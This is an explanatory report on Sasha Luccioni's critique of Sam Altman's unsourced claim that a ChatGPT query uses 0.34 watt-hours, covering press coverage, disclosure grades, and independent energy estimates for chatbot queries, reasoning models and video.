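# Sasha Luccioni's critique of Sam Altman's figure for the energy used by a ChatGPT query

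## What did Sam Altman claim about the energy used by a ChatGPT query?

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average query to the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. He did not explain where the number came from. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher who measures the environmental impact of artificial intelligence, dismissed it in WIRED nine days later. That September, she gave OpenAI's disclosure a D in Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?*

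Luccioni was then climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. She has a doctorate in AI, and according to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability* she left a research job at the bank Morgan Stanley in 2019 because she worried about how to justify the technology's emissions and water use. Much of her work since then has involved measuring AI's environmental impact. Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026) credits her with helping to develop CodeCarbon, software that estimates the carbon emissions from training and running a model. She also worked with Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce on the AI Energy Score, which ranks open-source models by efficiency. In May 2026 the two launched the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal where Luccioni is chief scientific officer, according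 to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*.

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open model and measure the electricity it uses. OpenAI does not publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the models behind ChatGPT, so outsiders have to estimate their energy use or rely on what the company tells them.

On 8 May 2025, Altman told a US Senate committee that the cost of AI would converge to the cost of energy, and that the supply of energy would limit the supply of AI. Luccioni (2025) replied in *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* that this makes sense only if one accepts ever-larger models as the way forward. She pointed to smaller models that need a fraction of the computing, and called for companies to be required to measure and disclose their energy use more rigorously. Less than four weeks after her reply, Altman repeated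 his Senate argument and gave a figure for the energy used by a ChatGPT query.

### The parenthesis

Altman gave the figure in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. In it, he argues that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence and that living through the change will feel manageable. He describes robots building more robots and, in some sense, data centres building more data centres. As that construction becomes automatic, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

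Altman gives the figure in a parenthetical aside while discussing the pace of technological progress in his essay. He writes that people are often curious about how much energy a ChatGPT query uses, and that the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, which is what an oven would use in a little over a second or an efficient lightbulb in a couple of minutes. He says it also uses about 0.000085 gallons of water, roughly a fifteenth of a teaspoon.

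Altman presents this figure as an answer to a common question, but it also supports the sentence before it. If the price of an answer can't fall below the cost of the electricity it uses, a reader will want to know that cost. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys the electricity for about 29,000 queries of 0.34 watt-hours, though Altman doesn't do this calculation himself. Near the end of the essay, he writes that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within grasp, and a figure this small makes that easier to believe. The essay doesn't mention climate or carbon emissions.

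A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules, and a thousand watt-hours make the kilowatt-hour used on household bills. Altman does not define "query", but the word normally means one message from a user and the reply to it. A language model writes the reply in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the chips have to run the model again for each new token, so a long answer takes more energy than a short one. Using a finished model this way is called inference. Training, the earlier process that sets the model's weights, also takes a great deal of electricity, and a per-query figure may or may not include a share of it.

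The arithmetic behind Altman's comparisons is correct. His figure of 0.34 watt-hours equals 1,224 joules, which a 10-watt LED bulb uses in 122 seconds and an oven drawing 1.1 kilowatts uses in 1.1 seconds. An electric oven can draw twice that power while heating up, and would then use the same energy in about half a second, so the comparison suits an oven that is already hot and switching its element on and off. His water figure converts to about 0.32 millilitres, or about a fifteenth of a US teaspoon, which holds 4.9 millilitres.

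None of this tests the figure, since the oven and bulb comparisons only restate it. Dividing 0.000085 gallons of water by 0.34 watt-hours gives an oddly round ratio of a quarter of a gallon per kilowatt-hour, to within rounding. That may be chance, but it is also what one would expect if somebody had multiplied the energy figure by a flat factor instead of measuring the water separately.

### What Altman left out

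In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed the figure as a real number at last and hoped it would end exaggerated estimates of AI's energy and water use. He then gave the fullest early list of the missing details he would need before he could use it.

Altman did not say which model his figure described. In June 2025, ChatGPT offered both GPT-4o and o3, a "reasoning" model that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. He also did not explain whether "average" meant the mean over every message or the energy of a typical one, and the two can differ greatly if a small share of very long requests uses much of the electricity. Mytton asked whether a query meant one exchange or a whole conversation, and what happens to the figure when the user uploads a PDF, asks for an image or sets off a web search.

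Altman also did not specify the system boundary, which is the list of what an energy figure counts. His figure could cover only the chips that run the model, or it could include the servers' other processors and memory, servers that idle while waiting for traffic, and the building's cooling, storage and networking. He did not say whether it includes any share of training either. Two companies could serve identical queries on identical machines and publish quite different figures because they counted different things.

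Altman also gave no method, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI metered its machines, calculated the figure from the rated power of its chips, or took someone else's estimate. He gave no date of measurement, which matters because ChatGPT changes every few months. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) still quoted 0.34 watt-hours but warned that Altman had published the figure before OpenAI released GPT-5 and its later upgrades.

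Altman also left out carbon emissions. Calculating them requires knowing where the data centres are, because a kilowatt-hour from a coal-heavy grid causes far more emissions than one from a hydroelectric grid. Water use depends on location as well, and Mytton asked whether Altman's water figure covered only the water that evaporates in cooling or also the water used to generate the electricity.

The last gap is the number of queries, which Mytton noted is needed to calculate total energy use from energy per query. He expected the total to rise even as each query used less energy.

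OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students, does not mention the figure of 0.34 watt-hours or explain how it was calculated, although the company last updated the page in June 2026, a year after Altman gave the figure. The page instead cites an estimate of about 0.3 watt-hours by the research group Epoch AI, and acknowledges that energy benchmarks for OpenAI's own models "aren’t yet published".

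### The first reports

Luccioni had reason to expect the press to repeat Altman's figure without comment. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 news articles found by April 2025 in a search for ChatGPT's energy consumption. Three quarters of them gave a figure for a query without mentioning any uncertainty or citing a source, usually an older figure of 3 watt-hours.

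Coverage of Altman's number was more careful than that, though not consistently. On the day the essay appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted the parenthesis containing the number without the preceding sentence, where Altman makes his argument about the cost of electricity. Reporters mostly treated the number as a statement about AI's environmental impact.

Some news outlets treated Altman's figures as a disclosure. In *This is how much energy a single search query consumes on ChatGPT*, published in Business Today on 11 June, Kumar (2025) wrote that Altman had "revealed" them. Kumar called them the most detailed public insight so far into the environmental impact of OpenAI's systems and thought they seemed to be part of a wider effort at transparency, though Altman had written nothing about such an effort. NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Reveals How Much Energy A ChatGPT Query Needs*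 (2025), published the next day, quoted Altman's parenthetical remark without a caveat about its source. In *Here’s how much power and water ChatGPT might be using per month*, Keegan told Sherwood News readers that they now had "hard numbers".

Peters's report for The Verge, *Sam Altman claims an average ChatGPT query uses ‘roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon’*, had the word "unsourced" directly under the headline. Peters had asked OpenAI how Altman arrived at the figures and got no immediate answer. *Altman: ChatGPT is more powerful than any human who has ever lived*, from the German technology site heise online, noted that he gave no details of the calculation. So did *One ChatGPT query uses same energy as a second of baking* (2025), a report of 15 June by the news agency dpa that ran in The Star. Both converted the water figure to 0.00032176 litres, giving five significant figures where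 the original had two. The dpa headline also attributed the claim to OpenAI, although it had appeared on Altman's personal blog. Mytton had drawn that distinction when he asked for official metrics and "not just a blog post from the CEO".

Two undated pieces focused on the lack of a methodology behind Altman's figure. Ijaz, in *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT Uses One-Fifteenth Of A Teaspoon Of Water*, put it in the headline. Pastor, in *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT’s Water and Energy Consumption Is Negligible*, was one of the few reporters to compare the energy figure with independent work, and found that it had no visible backing but agreed with Epoch AI's estimate. Few other reports separated the question of whether the figure had visible backing from whether it matched independent estimates. BGR's *How Much Energy And Water Does ChatGPT Consume?* said that "we finally know" the answer, then admitted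 a few lines later that the figure's origin was unclear.

Altman did not give the number of queries, so several writers supplied one. Keegan assumed that a reported 500 million weekly users each made ten queries a week, and calculated a total of about 7.4 gigawatt-hours a month, enough for some 8,200 American homes. He called his inputs rough, and the ten queries were a guess. Altman's figure is close to the one Google gave for a search in 2009, but The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search*, which offered no total, objected that a comparison per query hides how many more requests each person may now be making.

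Outlets scaled up Altman's water figure more often than his electricity figure, and two drew opposite conclusions from the same total. At a billion queries a day, his figure comes to 85,000 gallons of water. In PC Gamer's *OpenAI head Sam Altman claims a single ChatGPT query uses ‘one 15th of a teaspoon’*, Jeremy Laird compared this with the 322 billion gallons that the United States uses daily and concluded that, taken at face value, the water does not add up to a lot. Laird's percentage is too small by a factor of ten (the share is about 0.000026 per cent), but the error does not change his conclusion. He also advised caution about whether Altman's claim was accurate.

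Gizmodo's *Sam Altman’s Lies About ChatGPT Are Growing Bolder*, the most hostile of the early reports, treats the same 85,000 gallons as far too low to believe. It cites a University of California estimate that GPT-3, a much older model, used about half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 queries, and derives a "most optimistic" case of 31 million litres a day. But at half a litre for every 50 queries, a billion queries would use 10 million litres. Altman's figure is about 320,000 litres, so the gap is roughly thirtyfold, not the nearly hundredfold gap that Gizmodo calculated. A difference in what each side counted as water use could explain part of the gap. Similar ratios have stayed in use. Maui News reported that Luccioni told an audience in August 2026 that every 20 to 50 questions use a 500-millilitre bottle of water.

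Gizmodo is right that Altman offered no evidence for his numbers. But its headline uses the word "lies", and the article doesn't show that the numbers are false or that Altman knew they were. Gizmodo also calls them "internal figures", though Altman had not called them that, and complains in the next paragraph that he didn't say where his data comes from.

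## What did Luccioni object to, and how was it reported?

Luccioni objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell where Altman's figure came from or what it described. She did not argue that it was too low, either in her remark to WIRED or in her written criticism. Readers could easily miss this distinction because the remark was a crude joke and she did not publish her full reasons until three months later.

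### The remark in WIRED

In *How Much Energy Does AI Use?*, published in WIRED nine days after Altman's essay, Taft (2025) reported that experts thought the figure meant little without more context from OpenAI. They wanted to know what an "average" query was, whether it included image generation, and whether the figure covered the energy used to train the models and cool the servers. Luccioni also doubted the number, saying, "He could have pulled that out of his ass." Taft asked OpenAI how it had arrived at the figure and got no response.

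The article links Luccioni's remark to the experts' list with the words "as a result", so readers could easily attribute the whole list to her. She may have been one of the experts, but the remark attributed to her by name is only about where the number came from. She said only that Altman could have invented the figure, and nothing he had published ruled that out. OpenAI could have settled that question with a sentence or two about its method, though its silence isn't evidence that the number was made up.

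Luccioni also compared AI tools with cars. She told WIRED that car buyers can find out how many miles a car travels on a gallon of fuel, while people who use AI every day get no efficiency or emissions figures because no rule requires companies to publish them. She wanted regulators to treat this as a priority. The comparison helps explain what she found lacking in Altman's number. Fuel-economy ratings come from a standard test, so buyers can use them to compare cars. Altman's figure is more like an average for fuel used per trip that doesn't specify the car or the distance.

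In *The hidden environmental costs of a single AI prompt*, a Pioneers of AI podcast interview apparently recorded before Altman's essay, Luccioni called the energy use of a ChatGPT query the question that haunted her nightmares. She said OpenAI had never given a number and she didn't think it would. She also said her AI Energy Score ranks models against one another instead of leading with kilowatt-hours because most people don't know what a kilowatt-hour means, but they can use a ranking to pick the more efficient of two models.

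### The written version

Luccioni explained her reasons on 17 September 2025, in the Hugging Face post that gave OpenAI a D. She wrote it with Theo Alves da Costa of the consultancy Ekimetrics. They graded what OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had published that summer on how clear and sound each method was and how much each company disclosed. They gave Mistral a B and Google a B-minus. For OpenAI's method, they entered a row of question marks and the word "vibes".

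The authors call the grades subjective and say they rest on personal opinion. They give no scoring scheme from which somebody else could work out that OpenAI deserved a D and not, say, an F, so their reasons matter more than the letter. In OpenAI's favour, they note that this was the first public number about ChatGPT's environmental impact. Against it, they list four faults:

- The method is unclear.
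- Altman explained neither what an average query was nor which model he meant.
- He gave no carbon emissions.
- He gave no figure for cumulative use.

Mytton had raised much the same points, even while welcoming the number. The post's criticism of OpenAI doesn't mention training or cooling, which WIRED's experts had asked about. But Luccioni and Alves da Costa praise Google for counting idle machines and the data centre's overheads, so they may have thought that "lack of clear methodology" already covered the point.

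The missing model name is a serious gap because models can differ enormously in the energy they use. *Misinformation by Omission*, by Luccioni and colleagues, mentions GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o4-mini as candidates. An appendix lists test results for open models, counting only the energy used by the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computing. A thousand text-generation queries took 18.9 watt-hours on Google's small Gemma 7B and 3,426 watt-hours on Cohere's Command-R Plus, about 180 times as much. OpenAI's models may differ by far less, but without a name nobody can tell which of them the 0.34 watt-hours describes, or whether it is a blend of several.

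The word "average" causes a different problem because it is ambiguous. Suppose that out of 100 queries, 95 are short questions that use 0.2 watt-hours each and 5 are long jobs that use 3 watt-hours each. Together they use 19 + 15 = 34 watt-hours, so the mean is 0.34 watt-hours, the same as Altman's figure. The median, or the middle value when the queries are sorted by energy use, is only 0.2 watt-hours. A company could truthfully call either number the energy used by an average query. The long jobs use 44 per cent of the electricity but do not affect the median. If their number doubled to 10 in every 100, the mean would rise to 0.48 watt-hours and the median would stay at 0.2.

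Queries that use as much energy as the long ones in this example are realistic. According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, a query with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, would take around 2.5 watt-hours, and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have found more efficient ways to process very long inputs. In her podcast interview, Luccioni made a similar point about output, saying that a short question to a reasoning model can produce a very long answer.

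Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for its Gemini assistant is a median. Comparing it with Altman's 0.34 therefore doesn't show which service is more efficient, even if both numbers are correct. In the invented example, the service with a mean of 0.34 watt-hours has a median below Google's 0.24.

Luccioni and Alves da Costa still accept that Altman's figure can give an order of magnitude for ChatGPT's energy and water use, but they reject using it to compare ChatGPT with other text generators or to choose between OpenAI's own models. They use the figure themselves, multiplying it by an estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day to get about 310 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as some 30,000 American homes use. Their table gives the water figure as 0.32176 millilitres, with the same false precision as the dpa report.

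This concession is hard to reconcile with the joke. If Altman could have made the number up, it can't establish an order of magnitude by itself, and the authors don't explain why they trust it that far. By September, outside estimates of about 0.3 watt-hours were available. These would justify the concession, but only because they support Altman's number. A chief executive with access to the real data is also, arguably, unlikely to publish a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, but this reason to trust Altman gives outsiders no way to check his figure.

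### The older figure of 3 watt-hours

In the same week as the WIRED article, Luccioni and colleagues posted *Misinformation by Omission*, in which they argue that AI developers have become more secretive about environmental impacts and that poor estimates have taken the place of the missing information. The paper does not discuss Altman's figure, and its most recent data are from 3 June, a week before his essay.

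To measure the secrecy, the authors examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025, using a dataset compiled by Epoch AI. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if it released enough information for outsiders to make an estimate, such as the model's weights or the amount of computing used to train it. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10 per cent of that year's models. By early 2025, most new models had neither kind of disclosure. The authors suggest that the launch of ChatGPT may have started the decline, as companies began to treat their models as commercial products.

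They then looked at which models people were using, with data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models and publishes each model's traffic. In May 2025, 84 per cent of the tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14 per cent through models with indirect disclosure and 2 per cent through models with direct disclosure. Of the 20 most-used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had environmental data published by its developer. OpenRouter's traffic doesn't represent all AI use, since it excludes people who use ChatGPT in a browser. Including them would probably raise the 84 per cent, because OpenAI had published nothing about ChatGPT's energy use by then.

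The best-known estimate for a ChatGPT query was 3 watt-hours, often expressed as ten times the energy of a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to two statements. In a 2009 blog post, Google put an average search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a standard keyword search. That October, an article in the journal Joule used Hennessy's remark to estimate that each interaction used roughly 3 watt-hours.

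Neither input was a measurement of ChatGPT. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied its computing, so his comparison was second-hand. The search figure was 16 years old when the paper appeared, and Google had since rebuilt its search engine around different technology. Hennessy may well have been comparing money rather than electricity, a possibility the authors do not mention. He was talking about what an exchange cost, in an article about a "billion-dollar search problem", and an exchange that costs ten times as much does not necessarily use ten times the electricity.

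The estimate still spread widely. Of the 100 news articles in the authors' survey, 53 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with a Google search. Another 22 gave some other precise number for a ChatGPT query, which the authors think probably came from the same estimate. Only 5 called for transparency or warned readers that the true figures were unknown.

Luccioni and her co-authors also criticized a figure of 3 watt-hours, about nine times Altman's. If she had simply wanted AI to look as wasteful as possible, she would have had good reason not to challenge it. In the Pioneers of AI interview, she said that people had "just invented" both sides of the comparison between ChatGPT and Google, which is close to what she later said about Altman. That was an exaggeration, since the search figure came from Google itself. In each case, she objected that nobody could trace the number back to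 a measurement of ChatGPT. She did not claim that a language model could never use 3 watt-hours, and her own table lists Command-R Plus as using more.

The paper also corrects a common misreading of an estimate by one of its authors, Emma Strubell. In 2019 she and two colleagues estimated that one very large automated search for a better model design could emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. News outlets turned this into a claim about training AI models in general, although the same study included training jobs that emitted as little as 11.8 kilograms. However, Meta has since reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, about 40 times the "five cars" estimate. The paper is just as critical of the Boston Consulting Group's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent, because the firm did not show its calculations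 in detail.

They argue that inflated estimates also harm AI companies and make them even less willing to disclose anything. Luccioni may not always have avoided such estimates herself. The water-bottle comparison she reportedly made in August 2026 resembles the old estimate for GPT-3 and implies roughly 30 to 80 times as much water as Altman's figure. However, the comparison comes from a short newspaper report of a talk, which may have left out her caveats.

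### What later coverage kept

Some outlets repeated the joke along with the reason for it. Material Tech's *Assessing AI's energy appetite*, a newsletter item written soon after Altman's essay, quoted Luccioni and reported experts' view that the figure isn't meaningful without knowing how OpenAI calculated it. But it then cast doubt on Altman by saying that a University of California study had found that GPT-3 used 31 million gallons of water a day. Material Tech appears to have copied Gizmodo's total of 31 million litres with the wrong unit, making it nearly four times larger, and to have wrongly credited it to the university.

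Other writers made the same complaint without the joke. A week before the Hugging Face post, Bordoloi (2025) wrote in *The Growing Push for Transparency in AI Energy Consumption* that Altman, unlike Google, had not revealed how he reached his numbers, so readers had to take him at his word. Bordoloi also noted that the figure was close to Epoch AI's estimate, treating its plausibility as a separate question from whether anyone could check it. The article is wrong to say that OpenAI followed Google's example in disclosing its energy use, because Altman's essay came out two months before Google's study.

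The technology site BGR was more cautious after the release of GPT-5 than it had been in June. Its article *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* allows that Altman's number may be accurate but objects that he gave no context for it. The article raises the same questions as Luccioni about the average query and the choice of model, but does not name her. It also partly defends counting only the GPU servers, where AI's energy use is distinctive, because cooling, networking and storage are common to most large technology companies. Leaving out the rest would be reasonable if OpenAI had said it was doing so.

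In Sifted's *How green is your compute*, published later in 2025, Luccioni made the argument without mentioning Altman, saying that we have only "a very vague idea" of how much energy AI uses and that essentially all the available numbers are based on estimates. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* supports her wider complaint about secrecy. Its index of AI developers' openness found that ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Google and Mistral had received better grades from Hugging Face, but Stanford was looking at the impact of building models, while Luccioni and Alves da Costa were grading whatever each company had published that summer.

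By August 2026, some reports left out both the joke and the 0.34 watt-hour figure. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public but had not disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions. Luccioni told them that many businesses want to take sustainability into account when they use AI but are "flying blind". She was applying her objection from the previous September to corporate customers, who still had no published figures for comparing closed models with each other.

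Her own group, the Sustainable AI Group, now tries to supply that comparison. It can't measure closed models directly, so it uses open ones as stand-ins, and she described the results to Raimonde and Maxwell as estimates and proxies. In September 2026 the group published a dashboard ranking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by energy intensity. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported the group's finding that larger models, such as OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus, used nearly four times as much energy on average as the same companies' smaller ones. These numbers could be wrong because they don't come from the companies' own machines. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that if the companies think the numbers are wrong, he hopes they will prove it with actual data.

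## Is 0.34 watt-hours a plausible figure?

The figure is plausible for a short text question to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model when Altman wrote his essay. Outside researchers have estimated the energy for such a question without data from OpenAI, and their results are close to his. His number is therefore reasonable even if he made it up, as Luccioni joked he could have. But it is a poor guide to the energy used by reasoning models, video or coding agents, which can be tens or hundreds of times as much.

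### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI published its estimate in February 2025, four months before Altman's essay, so it could not have adjusted the result to match his. It starts from the size of the model and works towards the electricity:

1. OpenAI has not said how large GPT-4o is. Epoch AI assumes 400 billion parameters (another word for weights), the top of its own range, and assumes that the model uses a quarter of them for any one token. That leaves 100 billion active parameters.
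2. Each active parameter needs about two arithmetic operations per token, so a token takes 200 billion operations.
3. A reply of 500 tokens, or about 400 words, takes 100 trillion operations.
4. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed it would need about 0.1 seconds.
5. Chips that answer queries run far below full speed, largely because they wait for data from memory. At an assumed 10 per cent of full speed, the reply takes about one second of chip time.
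6. An H100 and its share of the server and building can draw up to 1,500 watts. At an assumed 70 per cent of that, the draw is 1,050 watts.

Drawing 1,050 watts for one second uses 1,050 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.3. That one second is a single query's share of the time of a chip that is answering many queries at once, so the user waits longer than a second.

Epoch AI supports the 10 per cent figure with market prices. Companies hosting Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B charged about $3.50 per million tokens of output, and an H100 rented for about $2 an hour. If the hosts made no profit, they spent the $3.50 on 1.75 hours of chip time. Generating a million tokens in that time requires about 130 trillion operations a second, or 13 per cent of the top speed in step 4. If the hosts did make a profit, the chips were running even faster, so 10 per cent looks slightly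 pessimistic.

The result is proportional to the length of the reply and the number of active parameters, and inversely proportional to the share of full speed. The table shows the result when one input changes and the others keep the values above.

| Input | Changed to | Result (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply of 500 tokens | 265 tokens | 0.15 |
| | 2,000 tokens | 1.2 |
| 100 billion active parameters | 50 billion | 0.15 |
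| | 220 billion | 0.64 |
| 10% of full speed | 30% | 0.10 |
| | 5% | 0.58 |
| 70% of full power | 60% | 0.25 |
| | 80% | 0.33 |

Power draw matters least because it can't vary much. The other inputs depend on facts that only OpenAI knows. Replies average about 265 tokens in a set of chatbot conversations that Epoch AI cites, while the older 3 watt-hour estimate is based on a reply of 2,000 tokens. The figure of 220 billion active parameters, from the blogger Andy Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, would by itself more than double the result. Epoch AI says that other reasonable assumptions could lower its estimate to about 0.1 watt-hours or raise it to between 1 and 4.

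The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to process the user's input. This energy is small for a typed question, but it makes up most of the total when somebody uploads a long document. The model relates the input's tokens to one another, and the work this takes grows with the square of the input's length, which is why Epoch AI's estimate rises to almost 40 watt-hours for an input of 100,000 tokens. The model stores the results, so follow-up questions about the same document don't use the full amount of energy again.

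### Estimating energy from response speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimate energy use from how quickly a commercial model answers. They add the delay before the first token to the time the model takes to write the rest, then multiply the total by the power of the hardware they think it runs on. For GPT-4o, they assume a server with eight H100 or similar chips that handles eight requests at once, and they add 12 per cent for the data centre's overhead.

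"How Hungry is AI?" estimates that a short GPT-4o query, with 100 tokens of input and 300 of output, uses 0.42 watt-hours, and that a query with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output uses about 2.9 watt-hours.

The estimate depends heavily on how many requests are processed at once. In the paper's sensitivity test, processing four at a time raises the short-prompt figure to about 0.76 watt-hours, and processing sixteen lowers it to about 0.24. According to the paper, a company with OpenAI's traffic can use larger batches without slowing its replies as much as a smaller company would, so the estimate of 0.42 watt-hours may be too high.

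The estimate for GPT-4o mini in "How Hungry is AI?" shows a weakness in the paper's method. OpenAI charges less than a tenth as much for this smaller model as for GPT-4o, yet the paper estimates that a short prompt takes more energy, 0.58 watt-hours. It infers from the model's slow replies that OpenAI runs it on older, less efficient chips. But Epoch AI points out that a company can also serve a model more cheaply by generating tokens more slowly. If OpenAI does this by putting more users on each chip, slow replies could mean less energy per query.

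In *EnergyLens*, Palladino, Palermo and colleagues (2026) measured open models on several makes of chip and found that the fastest setup and the most energy-efficient one differed in more than 20 per cent of the configurations they tested. This is a further reason for caution, but they did not test Jegham and colleagues' method or any OpenAI model, so their work doesn't show how large the error for GPT-4o might be.

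### How much the agreement proves

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and found five for typical chatbot services that lie between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Bahi calls the five independent, but one is Altman's figure. Another is Google's measurement of Gemini, and the other three are modeled estimates that rely on assumptions. Leaving out Altman's figure doesn't change the range, but the only measurement left is of a different company's product.

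The estimates from Epoch AI and from Jegham and colleagues also agree less closely than they appear to, because they assume replies of different lengths. Epoch AI assumes 500 tokens, and cutting that to the 300 assumed by Jegham and colleagues lowers its estimate to about 0.18 watt-hours. For replies of the same length, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 2.4.

Jegham and colleagues cite Altman's figure as evidence that their method works, and say he gave it for the default ChatGPT model, though he named no model. Their comparison is reasonable if one already trusts his figure, but it can't also be used to check it. Altman may have based his figure on a public estimate like Epoch AI's, in which case its match with Jegham and colleagues' estimate would prove nothing. There is no evidence that he did, but he hasn't ruled it out.

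Masley offers a cruder check that requires no guess about GPT-4o's size. He assumes that Microsoft and OpenAI own the equivalent of 800,000 H100 chips, the top of an estimated range, and that all of them run at their full 700 watts to answer a billion ChatGPT prompts a day. That comes to 13.4 watt-hours per prompt, or about 29 if each chip is counted at 1,500 watts to allow for servers and buildings. The true average for ChatGPT should be far lower, since the chips also do other work. This check rules out the most extreme claims, but it doesn't rule out 3 watt-hours.

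Masley also discusses a test of Llama 3.1 405B by MIT Technology Review, which measured the energy used by the chips and doubled it to cover everything else, arriving at 1.9 watt-hours per response. He thinks GPT-4o probably uses less, because it activates fewer parameters for each token. If he is right, the true figure for an ordinary question is unlikely to be ten times Altman's.

These checks make 0.34 watt-hours believable for a short text exchange in mid-2025, but they are too imprecise to distinguish it from 0.15 or 0.7. Luccioni conceded roughly this when she accepted the figure as an order of magnitude. Yet in May 2025 she had told MIT Technology Review that people should "stop trying to reverse-engineer numbers based on hearsay" and press companies for real ones. Her concession is reasonable largely because other people kept making such estimates.

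The estimates also leave out training. Epoch AI says that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. Spread over nine months of use at a billion messages a day, that energy adds 0.16 to 0.2 watt-hours to each message. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. This estimate doesn't contradict Altman's figure, because he never said whether his included training.

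### Does the exact figure matter?

Mytton welcomed Altman's number as a corrective and called it "several orders of magnitude" below most earlier estimates. That overstates the difference for electricity, since the popular estimate of 3 watt-hours is only about nine times as high. He still expected total use to grow, and cited a forecast that American data centres will use 6.7 to 12 per cent of the country's electricity by 2028, mostly because of AI.

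Masley makes the fullest case that individual chatbot use matters little for the climate. He was replying to MIT Technology Review's report the month before Altman's essay, but his argument also applies to Altman's number. At 0.3 watt-hours each, a billion messages a day would use as much electricity in a year as about 10,400 American homes. Adding images brings the total to about 13,700 homes' worth, which he says is less than the electricity used in Lexington, Massachusetts, a town of 35,000 people. He still supports the push for transparency, expects AI to become a huge part of the electricity grid and wants much stricter regulation of AI companies.

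His conclusion about individual users doesn't depend on Altman's figure being right. An average American household uses more than 28,000 watt-hours a day. Even at 3 watt-hours each, ten messages would add only about 0.1 per cent to that. The exact figure matters more to a company choosing between models for millions of queries, or to somebody estimating how much of a data centre's load comes from chat.

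Altman returned to the subject in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at an event hosted by The Indian Express, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. The interviewer asked whether one ChatGPT query used as much energy as 1.5 iPhone battery charges, a claim attributed to Bill Gates. Altman replied that it was nowhere near that much, according to Ammon News' *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot*. He was surely right about ordinary text queries. An iPhone battery holds very roughly 13 to 15 watt-hours, so 1.5 charges would be about 20 watt-hours, some 60 times Altman's figure of 0.34.

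Altman also complained that critics compare the energy needed to train an AI model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. Business Today (2026) quoted his reply: "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human." *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he went on to say that a person needs 20 years of life and food to become smart, and that humanity had to evolve for a long time before that. He thought it was fair to compare the energy a person and a trained model use to answer the same question, and that AI had "probably" caught up on energy efficiency.

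Altman has a point that a comparison should count the same things on both sides. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.34 watt-hours in about a minute, and many questions that ChatGPT answers would take a person longer. But people eat whether or not they are answering questions, while a data centre's electricity use adds to demand on the grid. His complaint also supports one of the objections to his own figure, because if it is unfair to count training on only one side, readers need to know whether the 0.34 watt-hours includes it.

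By September 2026, Altman was saying that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. In *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, Becker (2026) reported that experts found the public data too sparse to verify this. Altman may have reused his water figure from June 2025, since multiplying it by 38,000 gives 3.2 gallons, a commonly quoted figure for a California almond.

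### Reasoning models, video and agents

ChatGPT has changed since June 2025, so 0.34 watt-hours may be out of date even if it was right then. GPT-5 varies how much it reasons depending on the question. Jegham and colleagues estimate that it uses 0.67 watt-hours for a short query with minimal reasoning and 33.8, about 100 times Altman's figure, for a long query with high reasoning. They also estimate that a long query to the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers but only 7.4 on Microsoft's, so the hardware can matter as much as the model. These estimates depend on the same guesses about hardware as their figure for GPT-4o.

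Video can take far more energy. Masley cites MIT Technology Review's result of 944 watt-hours for one five-second clip from an open model, though he says many readers doubted it. Bahi found estimates as low as 4.3 watt-hours for short clips, so there is no useful typical figure yet.

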